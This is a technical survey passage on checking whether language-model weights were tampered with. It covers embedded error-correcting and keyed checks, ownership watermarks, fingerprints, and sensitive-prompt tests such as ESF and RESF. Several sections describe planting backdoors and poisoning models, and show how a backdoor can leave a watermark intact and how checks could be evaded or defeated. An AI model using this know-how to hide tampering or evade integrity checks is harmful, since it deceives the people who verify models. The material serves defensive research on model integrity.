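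These percentages are for single images, and a check would use several. If ten TinyImageNet images each had an independent 22% chance of changing label, at least one would change 92% of the time. But images near the same part of the boundary may well change together, which would make extra images less useful.

The models in these experiments were small and deterministic. ResNet50 has about 25 million weights, while a language model with 8 billion has roughly 300 times as many. A classifier picks its highest-scoring label, so an unchanged copy should return the same answer every time, and one different label is enough to raise an alarm. A language model that samples its tokens at random would give varying answers even if nobody had tampered with it. Even without random sampling, an input chosen to sit on a decision boundary may get a different answer on another processor that rounds numbers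 differently. Yin and colleagues changed the weights in all their sensitivity tests, so they give no false-alarm rate for an untouched model on different hardware. Sensitive prompts, the equivalent for a language model, would need to be tested separately.

### Error correction for language models

There is little direct evidence about fragile watermarks in language models. Liang and colleagues list three functions for language-model watermarks, none of which involves checking the weights. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes research on weight watermarks for these models as limited, and its own scheme is for proving ownership.

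Two systems from 2026 embed checks in the weights of language models. Both are mainly meant to stop changes in a running machine's memory, such as Rowhammer bit flips, and neither paper tests whether a customer could use the checks to verify a downloaded model.

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) hides the parity bits of an error-correcting code in a model's weights. A decoder uses these bits to find and reverse a limited number of errors. SANAI computes them from the top bits of weights in the most sensitive layers and uses a key to hide them in the low-order bits of other layers. In the configuration for language models, the code can repair 12 errors in each group of 12 weights, so an attack that flips only sign bits, one per weight, cannot cause more errors than the code can repair.

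The tests covered ten language models with 82 million to 13 billion weights. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an attack that flipped 160 bits cut the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 70% to 37%, and the decoder restored it to 70%. On the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, SANAI detected and repaired all 20 attacks, each flipping between 1 and 100 bits, with no false alarms. With only 20 trials, a method that missed one attack in ten would still have a 12% chance of a perfect score.

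Many of the results assume that errors affect only the protected layers and not the hidden parity. An attacker who knows the key can also concentrate errors in one group again and defeat the repair. SANAI does not reliably show whether someone has retrained a model. In tests on two image classifiers, ten rounds of fine-tuning at ordinary learning rates left the parity unchanged. In 4-bit models, the weights have too few spare bits to hold the parity.

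### SILK

Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed *SILK* for low-bit models. A processor repeatedly reads the weights from external memory, and an attacker may change them between reads. The design assumes that the chip is secure, but not the memory or the connections to it. SILK adds a keyed check to every 512 weights and verifies the checks as the weights arrive.

The embedding happens during quantisation with GPTQ, a method that rounds weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to make up for the error. SILK treats 512 rounded 4-bit weights as a unit. The last bits of these weights form a list z of 512 bits, which must satisfy

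Hz = c.

Here c is a 36-bit target and H is a secret table of 0s and 1s with 36 rows. Each row selects some of the 512 bits and requires the number of 1s among them to be odd or even, depending on the target. Because 36 conditions on 512 bits leave a huge number of solutions, SILK can look for one that does little harm to the model. It selects the 96 bits whose flips would do the least harm, finds a combination of them that meets all 36 conditions, and tries up to 40 improvements. GPTQ then compensates for the flips in later columns. The process takes about twice as long as GPTQ alone, and the owner has to repeat it for each new key.

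The target has to depend on the weights, but writing the check changes the weights. SILK solves this by linking units in a chain. A keyed function built on Ascon, a family of lightweight encryption methods, computes each unit's target from the upper three bits of its weights and everything earlier in the chain, including the previous unit's last bits. The unit's own last bits first affect the next unit's target. If an attacker changes the upper bits of a weight, that unit's check should fail. If the attacker finds another set of last bits that satisfies H, the next unit's check should fail. Each chain covers 32 units, or 8 kilobytes, and ends with a separate 128-bit tag that depends on every bit. The chain also includes the data's position, so a valid block fails if it is copied elsewhere.

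SILK gives the data more freedom as the evidence builds up:

1. When a unit passes its own check, it waits in a buffer.
2. When the next unit also passes, the processor may use the first one in its calculations.
3. When the final tag passes, results that depend on the data may leave the chip.

The wait in step 1 is necessary because SILK prefers some bit flips over others, which gives an attacker clues. In tests, exploiting these clues reduced the check's 36-bit strength by up to 9 bits. After step 2, the calculated chance of accepting forged weights is about one in a billion, even if the attacker makes the maximum of 64 failed attempts before the system locks the key. Requiring two further units to pass, instead of one, lowers the chance to about 1 in 2⁶¹. For the final tag, it is about 1 in 2¹²². These figures are theoretical because successful forgeries against the full-length checks would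 be too rare to observe. The team tested its attacks on step 2 against shorter checks of 4 to 8 bits, and the success rates agreed with the theory.

The same hardware protects activations and the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. The processor creates these as it runs, so GPTQ cannot prepare them in advance. SILK instead stores check bits using codes that the quantiser leaves spare. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, but many quantisers use only −127 to 127. SILK makes −128 a second way of writing zero, so each zero can hold one check bit without changing its value. When there are too few zeros, it overwrites the last bits of other values. It did this for 85.4% of the check bits in the 8-bit KV cache, and scores on a test of school mathematics were 0.4 percentage points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

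The weight checks also did little harm to accuracy. Qi and colleagues tested TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Average perplexity rose by less than 0.4% in the standard 4-bit format, and the increase stayed below 1% for every model and key. On TinyLlama, writing the check into fixed positions raised perplexity by 29.5%. Choosing the bits that did the least harm reduced the increase to 0.45%, and adjusting later columns to compensate reduced it to 0.07%.

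The usual alternative is to store separate authentication codes beside the data. The table compares SILK with a version of this approach that uses a short code for every 256 bytes and a longer one for every 32 blocks. The time and energy figures are for reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B at 4 bytes per clock cycle.

| Cost | SILK | Separate codes |
|---|---|---|
| Extra data stored with 4-bit weights | 0.2% | 1.76% |
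| Extra time | 0.41% | 1.95% |
| Increase in energy × time, ordinary memory | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Increase in energy × time, high-bandwidth memory | 9.2% | 10.9% |
| Chip area of the checking logic | 25,800 µm² | 20,200 µm² |

SILK can be slower than a system that starts calculating before it has checked anything and verifies one tag per 8 kilobytes before releasing the result. That system added only 0.25% to the time, but it gives a weaker guarantee because unverified weights enter the calculation. SILK's total area, including its buffers, was equal to 25% of the area of the small accelerator in the experiment. These results come from a detailed hardware design and simulation, not a manufactured chip, and an operator could not add SILK to graphics processors already in use.

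The threat model covers attackers who modify, reorder or cut short the data in memory, or replay old data. It excludes physical attacks, denial of service, leaks through timing or power use, and malicious models that the owner has authorised. In the simulated tampering tests, no result that depended on altered weights, activations or cache entries left the chip.

### What a mark adds to a hash

Ordinary hashes can also locate the damage if the owner hashes the file in pieces rather than as a whole, so this ability is less of an advantage than it first appears. One SHA-256 hash for every 8 kilobytes would add about 0.4% to the size of the model, compared with SILK's 0.2%.

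The ability to check weights during inference is a stronger reason to use an embedded mark. An operator could hash the weights in memory at intervals, but the model might answer many requests between a bit flip and the next hash. SILK checks the weights on every read, before the answer leaves the chip, and most of the data it needs for the check is read along with the weights.

The mark also reduces the need for a separate record but does not remove it, and someone still has to protect the key. SILK stores its final tags outside the weights and relies on trusted information about which version belongs where. Without an outside record of the version, an attacker could restore an old copy that the owner had marked with the same key.

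Embedding a mark changes the weights, so the marked file no longer matches the publisher's signed hash. SILK assumes a different key for each device, so every device would hold slightly different weights. An operator would therefore need to verify the publisher's signature before embedding the mark, embed it in a trusted place, and record a new hash for each copy.

Like a hash, a mark gives no protection against poisoning that came before it.

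### Harmless changes

Hashes and exact marks also raise alarms over harmless edits, and this happens easily with quantised models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studied popular models in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. Two people can quantise the same weights with the same program and get different files. One cause is a compiler setting that decides whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. None of the 198 popular repositories examined recorded the full build environment, which a third party would need to rule out such differences.

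A verifier might try to accept small differences of this kind and reject larger ones. Liu and Tsai found that their statistical test could mistake randomly scattered edits for honest variation when they changed as many as 0.2% of the weights, which is 14 million weights in a model with 7 billion. Even larger edits could go unnoticed if the verifier had to allow for a wider range of build environments. The test completely missed a targeted edit to the table that converts tokens into numbers. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend making honest builds identical and comparing them exactly. One compiler setting made builds identical on all the platforms they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

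Semi-fragile watermarks build the tolerance into the sensitive inputs instead. In the method of Yuan and colleagues, which the survey by Gao and colleagues describes, the owner creates an input by minimising

L₁ + αL₂.

The two terms balance placing the input near the decision boundary against making the model's scores for it resemble those for a natural image, and α controls that balance. An input further from the boundary should tolerate lighter edits to the model, but it responds only to how far the nearby boundary moves. A backdoor that moves the boundary less than ordinary pruning does would probably go undetected.

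## Ownership watermarks as evidence of integrity

Designers build ownership watermarks to survive changes to a model. Testing for one may take no more than a page of the model's text, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 count against using the result as an integrity check. They count against inferring from an intact watermark that nobody has touched the model, or from a missing one that somebody has tampered with it.

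### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known scheme in 2023. It favours a secret and constantly changing set of tokens. According to *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026), before each new token the software feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function, which labels a fraction γ of the vocabulary green and the rest red. The software then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token and draws the next token as usual.

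The effect is smaller when one token already has most of the probability. If green tokens have 25% of the probability, a boost of δ = 2 raises their share to 71%. If a single red token has 99% and green tokens have the remaining 1%, the same boost raises the green share to only about 7%. Text with many near-certain tokens, such as arithmetic, therefore carries a weaker watermark.

To test a text, the owner works out the green lists again with the key and counts the green tokens. If N of the L tokens are green, the test statistic is

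z = (N − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L).

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.1. If the owner counts 80, z is about 4.9. Assuming that the tokens' colours are independent, about one in 450,000 unmarked texts would contain at least 80 green tokens. A count of 65 would pass the threshold of z = 2.33, which about 1% of unmarked texts exceed.

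The result is evidence about where the text came from. Nothing in the formula refers to the weights of the model that wrote it.

Most studies of these marks report the share of the marked model's texts that pass the test, which can be called the recognition rate. They set the threshold so that 1% or 5% of unmarked texts also pass, which are false matches.

### Putting the mark into the weights

A company that runs its own model can boost green tokens while sampling. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave that step out, so the owner has to build the preference for green tokens into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that train this preference into the model and methods that edit the weights directly.

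The usual training method is distillation. The original model with the green boost acts as the teacher, and a copy of the model, the student, learns to imitate it by minimising

Σ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ),

where qₜ and pₜ are the teacher's and student's next-token distributions at position t, and KL measures how far apart they are. Afterwards the student favours green tokens under ordinary sampling, and the owner can use the same z-test.

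Student models learn the watermarking rule imperfectly. When Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, trained Llama-3-8B on watermarked text, its share of green tokens drifted from the teacher's and its text became harder to recognise. Their method, OpenMark, trains the rule and the student together, so that the detector tests for the pattern the student has learned. At a false-positive rate of 1%, OpenMark recognised 92% of the student's texts, compared with 83% for ordinary distillation.

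GaussMark is a method of the other type. The owner adds slight random noise ξ to some of the weights and keeps the noise as the key. To test a text y, the owner computes the gradient of the original model's log-probability for y, which is the direction in which those weights would have to move to make y more likely. The statistic

ψ = ξ·∇log p(y) / (σ‖∇log p(y)‖),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, measures how well that direction lines up with the key. For unrelated text ψ follows a standard normal distribution, so the owner can read it like z. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, strengthen the mark by rewarding the model during further training for writing text with a high ψ. On Llama-2-7B this raised the recognition rate from 71% to 98% at 1% false matches, with little difference from GaussMark in the quality of the text.

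*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) edits only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into token scores. It adds a product of three tables to this layer. The first rearranges the internal states so that passages with similar meanings lie close together, the second uses each state's position to select from a fixed set of green lists, and the third applies the boost. The detector's score measures how much more likely the text is under the marked model than under the original. This design makes the mark harder to remove by paraphrasing, but no single false-match rate applies to all text, because the score's usual value on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it.

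A customer cannot run any of these tests alone, because they all require a secret that the owner holds. GaussMark and OpenStamp also require the unmarked original weights. OpenStamp does not work for a model whose original weights are already public, since anyone could subtract them from the marked weights and recover the mark. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the owner offer detection as an online service, but the customer would then have to trust the owner's answer.

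### Query-and-answer marks

An owner can also train a model to give a prearranged answer to a secret question, which many papers call a fingerprint. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) tested two designs in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*. Instructional Fingerprinting uses eight queries made of random characters that all have the same random answer, and one correct reply is enough to identify the model. Scalable Fingerprinting uses up to 1,024 ordinary questions with slightly wrong answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany.

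Both designs are backdoors in the technical sense. The owner planted them for a harmless purpose, but a backdoor detector has no obvious way to distinguish them from malicious ones and might flag them.

Gloaguen and colleagues propose a less conspicuous mark. They distil the red-green rule into the model for French prompts only. The owner later sends 1,000 French prompts and computes a single z for all the answers. Each answer can have 200 tokens, so the test may cover 200,000. Over that many tokens, a green share of 25.5% instead of the expected 25% gives a z of about 5.2, compared with 0.16 for a single 200-token text.

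The quality of the French text drops more than the paper suggests. Hwang and colleagues found that the figure it reports as perplexity is actually the average uncertainty of the model's own predictions. They reproduced the marked Llama-3.1-8B and gave it creative-writing prompts in French. True perplexity rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and the average score from an AI judge fell from 7.8 to 3.7. To fix this, they boost only green tokens that are already nearly as likely as the model's top choice. This makes the mark in each answer sparser, but the owner can compensate by collecting many answers.

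### When the mark survives

Quantisation and pruning do little to weaken a good ownership mark, even when pruning sets half the weights to zero. The table gives recognition rates at a false-match rate of 5%. The first two columns come from Gloaguen and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, and the third from Xue and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B.

| Change to the model | Distilled red-green | GaussMark | OpenMark |
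|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 99% | 96–99% | 93–97% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 98–99% | 95–97% | 94–98% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% | 96–97% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 99% | 96% | – |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | – |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | – |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 57% |

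The first two columns use only 100 texts per setting, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. The mark survives compression because compression methods try to preserve the model's outputs, and the mark is part of those outputs. OpenStamp's mark also survived quantisation on Llama-2-7B. At a 1% false-match rate, its recognition rate was 99.8% before quantisation and 100% after it, at both 8 and 4 bits. Zhao and colleagues also found that MarkTune's mark remained detectable after 8-bit quantisation, pruning and merging.

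A mark can even transfer from one model to another. Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked student to imitate the next-token distributions of a marked teacher with the same architecture, and the student acquired most of the teacher's detectability. The French mark was even more persistent, passing all five checks in every scenario that Gloaguen and colleagues tried, including fine-tuning on French conversations, because a very faint preference can be detected from 1,000 answers.

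A backdoor can leave the watermark undisturbed. Suppose that 40% of a model's tokens are green on ordinary prompts, and that an attacker adds a backdoor whose answers are unmarked, with only 25% green tokens. If one test prompt in a thousand contained the trigger, the overall green share would fall from 40% to 39.985%. A tester who does not know the trigger will probably never send it, in which case the share will not change. The malicious answers may well carry the watermark too, since the attacker has no particular reason to remove it.

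Planting the backdoor could weaken the mark, but the attacker may need too little training for that to happen. Lelle needed only 25 poisoned examples to create a backdoor in an adapter, and the distilled red-green mark survived 2,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on maths.

### BackFlush

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, tested watermarked models that contained backdoors. In their scenario, an attacker downloads a watermarked model, poisons it and uploads the result. The defender wants to remove the backdoor without destroying the owner's watermark.

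Before any treatment, all three models passed the owner's watermark check, even though their backdoors worked on 93.3% to 98.5% of triggered prompts. This is the most direct evidence that an intact watermark does not rule out a backdoor.

BackFlush checks whether a model is poisoned by training it on a new, artificial trigger. A model that already has a backdoor should learn the new one more easily, so its error at the start of training should be lower than a clean model's. To remove the backdoor, BackFlush trains the model on harmless extra material (science questions in the experiments) and then makes it unlearn that material. Rachapudi and colleagues found that this largely removed the old backdoor too.

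They tried two ways of unlearning. Gradient ascent trains the model to make larger errors on the extra material. The alternative records the model's internal vector for that material, h₀, and minimises

1 − cos(h, −h₀),

which turns the current vector h until it points the opposite way. This loss can never exceed 2, whereas gradient ascent has no such limit and can damage other behaviour. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, along with W2SDefense, an earlier method that retrains the suspect to imitate a clean model.

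| Treatment | Backdoor success | Watermark check | Perplexity on simple stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | Pass | 5.7 |
| BackFlush with rotation | 1.0% | Pass | 6.4 |
| BackFlush with gradient ascent | 1.4% | Fail | 10.5 |
| W2SDefense | 44.4% | Fail | 11.6 |

The watermark check passed on Mistral-7B both with a working backdoor and without one. It failed when the backdoor was nearly gone, but also when the backdoor still worked almost half the time. Anyone who used the watermark to judge whether the model was safe would have accepted the most dangerous version and rejected one of the two cleanest.

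The repair looks promising, but the evidence for it is limited. The paper never names the watermark and reports only whether it passed, so a much weaker watermark that still passed would look the same as an undamaged one. The text and the results table also give different sizes for two of the three models. The detection step needs a clean baseline model, which a user may not have. The paper shows training-error curves for this step but no detection or false-alarm rates.

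It is also unclear why the watermark survives the rotation. Rachapudi and colleagues describe watermarks as pairs of triggers and responses that work just as backdoors do. They attribute the watermark's survival to the rotation's gentler training signal, but that does not obviously explain why the rotation removes backdoors and not the watermark. If the watermark survives because the model learned it more thoroughly, an attacker might be able to make a backdoor equally durable.

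Because of this resemblance, BackFlush's detection step might also mistake an honest owner's mark for an attack if the clean baseline has no query-and-answer mark. The paper does not test this case. Five of the seven earlier defences in its comparison also destroyed the watermark. An owner who uses such a mark would be wise to disclose it to whoever scans the model for triggers.

### When the mark is missing

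Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally remove most of a mark. Full fine-tuning on web text reduced the recognition rate of the distilled red-green mark from 99% to 35% in 500 steps, and to 22% in 2,500. OpenMark was designed to resist this, but its rate still fell to 70% after 300 steps of training on maths problems and to 37% after 1,500. MarkTune's mark faded no faster than GaussMark's under LoRA fine-tuning, and because it started stronger, it was still usable after 1,500 steps.

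Fine-tuning often weakens a watermark most on text similar to the new training data. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) embedded a red-green watermark in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then fine-tuned the model on German instructions. At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate fell from 99% to 35% on English text and from 99% to 14% on German text.

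Two testers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they use different prompts. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a common set of instructions and answers. The test still detected the distilled red-green watermark in 95% of texts when the model continued news articles, but in an average of only 9% when it answered instructions, with wide variation between runs. OpenStamp did better, at 100% for news and 70% for instructions. A tester using news prompts would conclude that nobody had altered the model, while one using instructions might suspect an attack, when the cause was a routine step in making a chatbot.

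Merging has a similar effect. When Scharff and colleagues merged a model carrying GaussMark with its unmarked original in equal parts, the recognition rate fell from 89% to 34%. They also took two descendants of a model carrying a distilled red-green mark, one fine-tuned on German and the other on maths, and averaged their weights equally. The mark was recognisable in only 5% of the merged model's maths answers.

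Their remedy is to rehearse the merge while putting in the mark. At each training step, they form a temporary model

θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀,

where θ is the model in training, θ₀ is the unmarked original and α is a random number between 0.1 and 1. They measure how well the temporary model imitates the watermarked teacher, and adjust θ to improve it. With this training, the German–maths merge carried a recognisable mark in 42% of maths answers instead of 5%, and in 73% of German texts instead of 26%. The training helped with two other merging methods as well, but did almost nothing for English text after German fine-tuning, where the recognition rate was 34%.

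Making a watermark more robust to changes in the weights strengthens it as evidence of ownership but weakens it as evidence that nobody has tampered with the model. If a watermark survives when half of another model is mixed into the weights, finding the watermark cannot rule out that someone has done this.

Query-and-answer marks can fail even when the weights have not changed. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, Scalable Fingerprinting identified an unaltered Llama-3.1-8B every time under normal conditions, but failed all five checks once the provider added a short standing instruction to acknowledge the user's question. A provider can also refuse to answer suspicious queries. An AI judge detected the random strings of Instructional Fingerprinting while wrongly flagging fewer than 3% of ordinary queries and replies. It did not catch the natural-looking questions used by the other two methods.

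A watermark test can miss text from an untouched model by chance. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GaussMark failed to recognise 29% of the texts from an unmodified Llama-2-7B at a 1% false-positive rate, so a single failed test is weak evidence of tampering. Determined attackers can also remove some watermarks, or imitate them in text that the marked model never wrote.

A more careful tester could record the recognition rate at release and look for a later drop. Full fine-tuning on maths for 500 steps reduced the recognition rate of the distilled red-green mark from 99% to 75%, and a drop that large would be unlikely to occur by chance with 100 texts in each measurement. The ownership mark could therefore serve as a crude detector of change, but the tester would have to keep the prompts and sampling settings the same, and authorised fine-tuning would trigger the detector as readily as tampering.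 Fragile watermarks, which are designed to detect changes, respond to far smaller edits.

### Lineage and crude replacement

Ownership marks are much better at showing which model a text came from. Xue and colleagues put separate OpenMark watermarks into Llama-3-8B, GPT-J-6B and Phi-2, then ran each detector on text from all three. The detectors flagged 90.9% to 92.2% of texts from their own model and 0.4% to 1.3% of texts from the other two. The false-match rate for unmarked text from the same base model was also low, at 1.28%.

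With these rates, a few texts are enough for a strong test. Suppose an owner collects ten answers from a service and concludes that it runs a descendant of Llama-3-8B if at least five pass. If the answers are independent, this rule would wrongly reject the marked model about once in 24,000 tests and accept one of the other two models less than once in ten million. An owner could use the test to show that a company is selling a licensed model under another name. The evidence would be strong if the company had only quantised or pruned the model. Heavy fine-tuning would weaken it, and the owner would need more answers.

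The same test can detect when a provider promises a marked model but serves an unrelated one, because the recognition rate should fall from about 90% to about 1%. A replacement that handles only a few requests is harder to detect this way, and finding it requires tests that compare the service's answers with those of a reference model.

Zhao and colleagues tested marked text with the wrong keys and found matches at close to the expected false-match rate. An owner could therefore learn which release a provider is using by giving each release its own key, provided that each starts from unmarked weights. A provider that served a 4-bit copy of the right release, or a copy with a backdoor, would still pass the check.

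## Test prompts that react to small weight changes

A customer who can only reach a model through an interface can still use sensitive prompts to check whether it has been changed. The model's owner uses the weights to optimise these prompts so that a small edit to the model changes the answer. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) brought this idea from image classifiers to language models, and *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presented a more statistical version four months later. In both schemes, a trusted third party keeps the prompts and gives them to customers, because a provider who saw them in advance could prepare for them.

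### Why one changed answer proves little

The older method, from *VerIDeep* (2018), compares a classifier's answer with a single recorded one. This comparison doesn't work for a language model that samples its tokens at random, because an untouched copy can give a different answer. For example, if the reference model gives its most likely first token 90% of the time on each of five prompts, an untouched copy would give a different token on at least one prompt in 41% of checks.

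Choosing more sensitive inputs can make the problem worse. Inputs that produce a near-tie between two answers work well for testing a classifier, but a language model would change its answer to them about half the time, even if nobody had changed its weights.

Hu and colleagues adapted two classifier methods, sensitive samples and *PublicCheck* (2022), by treating the most likely token as the label. With one prompt, these methods detected 11% to 15% of poisoned copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 42% to 89% for RESF. Hu and colleagues also report that the adapted methods often flagged intact models, but give no false-alarm rates for these methods.

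To allow for randomness, the owner has to record more than one answer. ESF records which tokens an intact model might produce, and RESF also records how often it should produce each one.

### How ESF finds its prompts

Let f(W, x) be the scores that a model with weights W gives to the possible next tokens after prompt x. ESF defines the prompt's sensitivity as the overall size of the derivative:

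S(x, W) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖.

Maximising S directly is slow, because the search has to differentiate something that is already a derivative. ESF therefore looks only at the last layer, which computes the scores as W_L·a + b, where a is the list of activations entering the layer. The derivative of each score with respect to its own row of weights is simply a. With d tokens in the vocabulary, this gives

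‖∂f/∂W_L‖ = √d · ‖a‖.

The last layer's sensitivity is therefore proportional to the length of a. ESF starts from a random source text and repeatedly adjusts it to make a longer:

x ← x + η·∇ₓ‖a‖,

where η is the step size.

Bai and colleagues argue that any increase in the last layer's sensitivity also raises the whole model's, but this does not follow from their proof. The proof shows only that the ratio of the two stays between two constants, A and B. If the last layer's sensitivity doubles, the whole model's is certain to rise only when B is less than twice A, and in a deep network B could be far larger than that.

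The experiments are more convincing than the proof. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the sensitivities of different layers rose together during the search. The shortcut reduced detection somewhat. When the team poisoned that model by retraining its last three layers, one ESF prompt detected the change 47.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a prompt optimised on the full derivative. With five prompts, the rates were 99.6% and 100%.

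The shortcut also reduced the time to generate one prompt for Llama-3-8B from 17 minutes to five on two NVIDIA H20 processors. The owner generates 2,500 prompts and keeps the 500 most sensitive, so generating them one after another would still take almost nine days for this model.

### The recorded tokens and the choice of prompts

The owner records the 50 most likely first tokens for each prompt. The customer sends the prompt once and raises an alarm if the first token of the answer is not on the list.

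Many services sample only from the K most likely tokens, a setting called top-K. If K is 50 or less, an untouched model should never produce a token outside the list. Temperature makes no difference, because it changes how often each token appears but not the tokens' order. Rounding on a different processor might still swap two tokens near the bottom of the list. ESF cannot detect a change that only redistributes probability among the 50 listed tokens.

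When a customer wants several prompts, ESF chooses ones that differ from each other. It picks the first at random from the pool and then repeatedly adds

s* = argmax over s of [ min over chosen s′ of ‖a(s) − a(s′)‖ ],

which is the prompt whose activations are furthest from those of its nearest neighbour among the prompts already chosen. Prompts with different activations should react to different weight changes.

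On the model with three poisoned layers, two randomly chosen prompts detected the change 61.6% of the time, while two prompts chosen this way detected it 88.2% of the time. Diversity may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the rule also favours prompts with long activation vectors, and ESF uses that length to measure sensitivity.

### KL divergence and RESF's objective

RESF starts from a general measure of how easily a tester can tell two distributions apart. If the reference model gives token y the probability p₀(y) and the tampered model gives it p₁(y), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

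KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) = Σ p₀(y) log(p₀(y)/p₁(y)).

This divergence is the average evidence that one answer from the reference model provides against the tampered one. In the earlier yes-or-no example, where the reference answers "no" 10% of the time and the tampered copy 40%, the divergence is 0.226. Over 20 answers from the reference, the evidence adds up to about 4.5 on average, so the answers are typically about 90 times as likely under the reference as under the copy.

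With many queries and a fixed false-alarm rate, the best test's chance of missing the tampering shrinks roughly as e^(−n·KL), where n is the number of queries and KL is the KL divergence. Hu and colleagues also claim that a higher divergence always makes a single-query test more powerful, which is not true in general. But RESF sends many queries, so the divergence is still a sensible target.

The owner cannot compute it, however, without knowing how somebody will alter the model. For a small weight change Δ, the divergence is approximately

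KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F = Σ p₀(y) ∇log p₀(y) ∇log p₀(y)ᵀ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the token probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. Because the direction of Δ is unknown, RESF searches for a prompt with a large trace, tr F. The trace is the sum of F's diagonal entries and reflects the average response over all directions.

Even the trace is expensive, because it involves a gradient for every token in the vocabulary. RESF replaces it with the gradient of a single number, the entropy

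H = −Σ p₀(y) log p₀(y),

which is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability. The two are linked by

tr F ≥ ‖∇H‖² / (log|V|)²,

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. One step in the printed proof fails for very rare tokens, but the inequality holds for any realistic vocabulary.

A large entropy gradient therefore implies a certain amount of sensitivity, but a sensitive prompt can have an entropy gradient of zero. If two tokens are tied at 50% each, entropy is at its maximum, so its gradient is zero, even though the probabilities are most sensitive to the weights there. With two tokens, the entropy gradient is largest at a split of about 82% to 18%.

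The full objective subtracts a penalty for entropy:

J(x) = ‖∇H‖ − λH,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the intact model's answers steadier, but a very steady answer is also hard to shift. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, show that the detectability of a small change depends on its direction and on how spread out the answers are. For two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the signal per query is proportional to p(1 − p). Detecting the same small shift in scores takes about 25 times as many queries when one token has 99% of the probability as when the two are tied.

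RESF's compromise between the entropy gradient and low entropy worked better than optimising for either alone. With one prompt, it detected 42% of cases in which Qwen2.5-0.5B had a poisoned LoRA adapter. Prompts optimised only for the entropy gradient detected 29%, and those optimised only for low entropy detected 16%.

The search begins with 20 random tokens. For 500 steps, RESF adjusts the numerical vectors that represent these tokens, and the vectors can take values that match no real token. Over another 200 steps, it replaces the vectors with real tokens while trying to preserve the prompt's sensitivity. Generating 100 prompts for a model with 7 billion weights took about eight hours on two H20 processors.

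### Telling weight changes from temperature changes

RESF records the reference model's first-token probabilities at a temperature of 0.7 and keeps the tokens above 1%. If an intact copy runs at temperature T, its probabilities for these tokens become

qᵢ(β) = pᵢ^β / Σ pⱼ^β, with β = 0.7/T.

Suppose the recorded probabilities are 60% for "Yes", 30% for "Sure" and 10% for "No". Halving the temperature changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. No temperature could change them to 60%, 10% and 30%, because that would put "No" ahead of "Sure".

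The customer sends the same prompt up to 100 times and applies two tests as the answers arrive:

1. The support check, Rule E, looks for unlisted tokens that appear too early. If the intact model produces an unlisted token with probability p_out, and the allowed false-alarm rate is α, RESF raises an alarm when one appears within the first N = ⌈log(1 − α)/log(1 − p_out)⌉ answers.
2. The shape check, Rule P, starts at the 30th answer. It finds the value of β that best fits the counts so far, works out how often each token should have appeared, and computes χ² = Σ (nᵢ − eᵢ)²/eᵢ, where nᵢ is the actual count and eᵢ the expected one. A value above a threshold raises an alarm.

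The customer may check the shape up to 71 times, so RESF gives each check 1/71 of the total 5% allowance for false alarms. If 100 answers contained 60 "Yes", 10 "Sure" and 30 "No", RESF's best permitted fit would be β = 1, which predicts 60 "Yes", 30 "Sure" and 10 "No". The statistic would be 53.3, above the threshold of 14.5.

The shape check has little data to compare when the record is short. If only two tokens are above 1%, at 90% and 10%, a tampered model that gives them 95% and 5% looks exactly like an intact model at a lower temperature. The entropy penalty makes such short records more likely.

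The support check also has a small mistake. The brackets in its formula round N up, so the false alarm rate can exceed the allowance. With α = 1% and p_out = 0.5%, N is 3, and an intact model will produce an unlisted token within three answers about 1.5% of the time. Rounding down would keep the rate within 1%.

Temperature still affects the results. False alarms on an intact Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 1.53% at a temperature of 0.7 to 2.12% at 1.0, because unlisted tokens became more likely. At a temperature of 0.1, the answers varied so little that detection got worse, though five prompts still detected poisoning at least 84% of the time.

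### Detection with one prompt and with five

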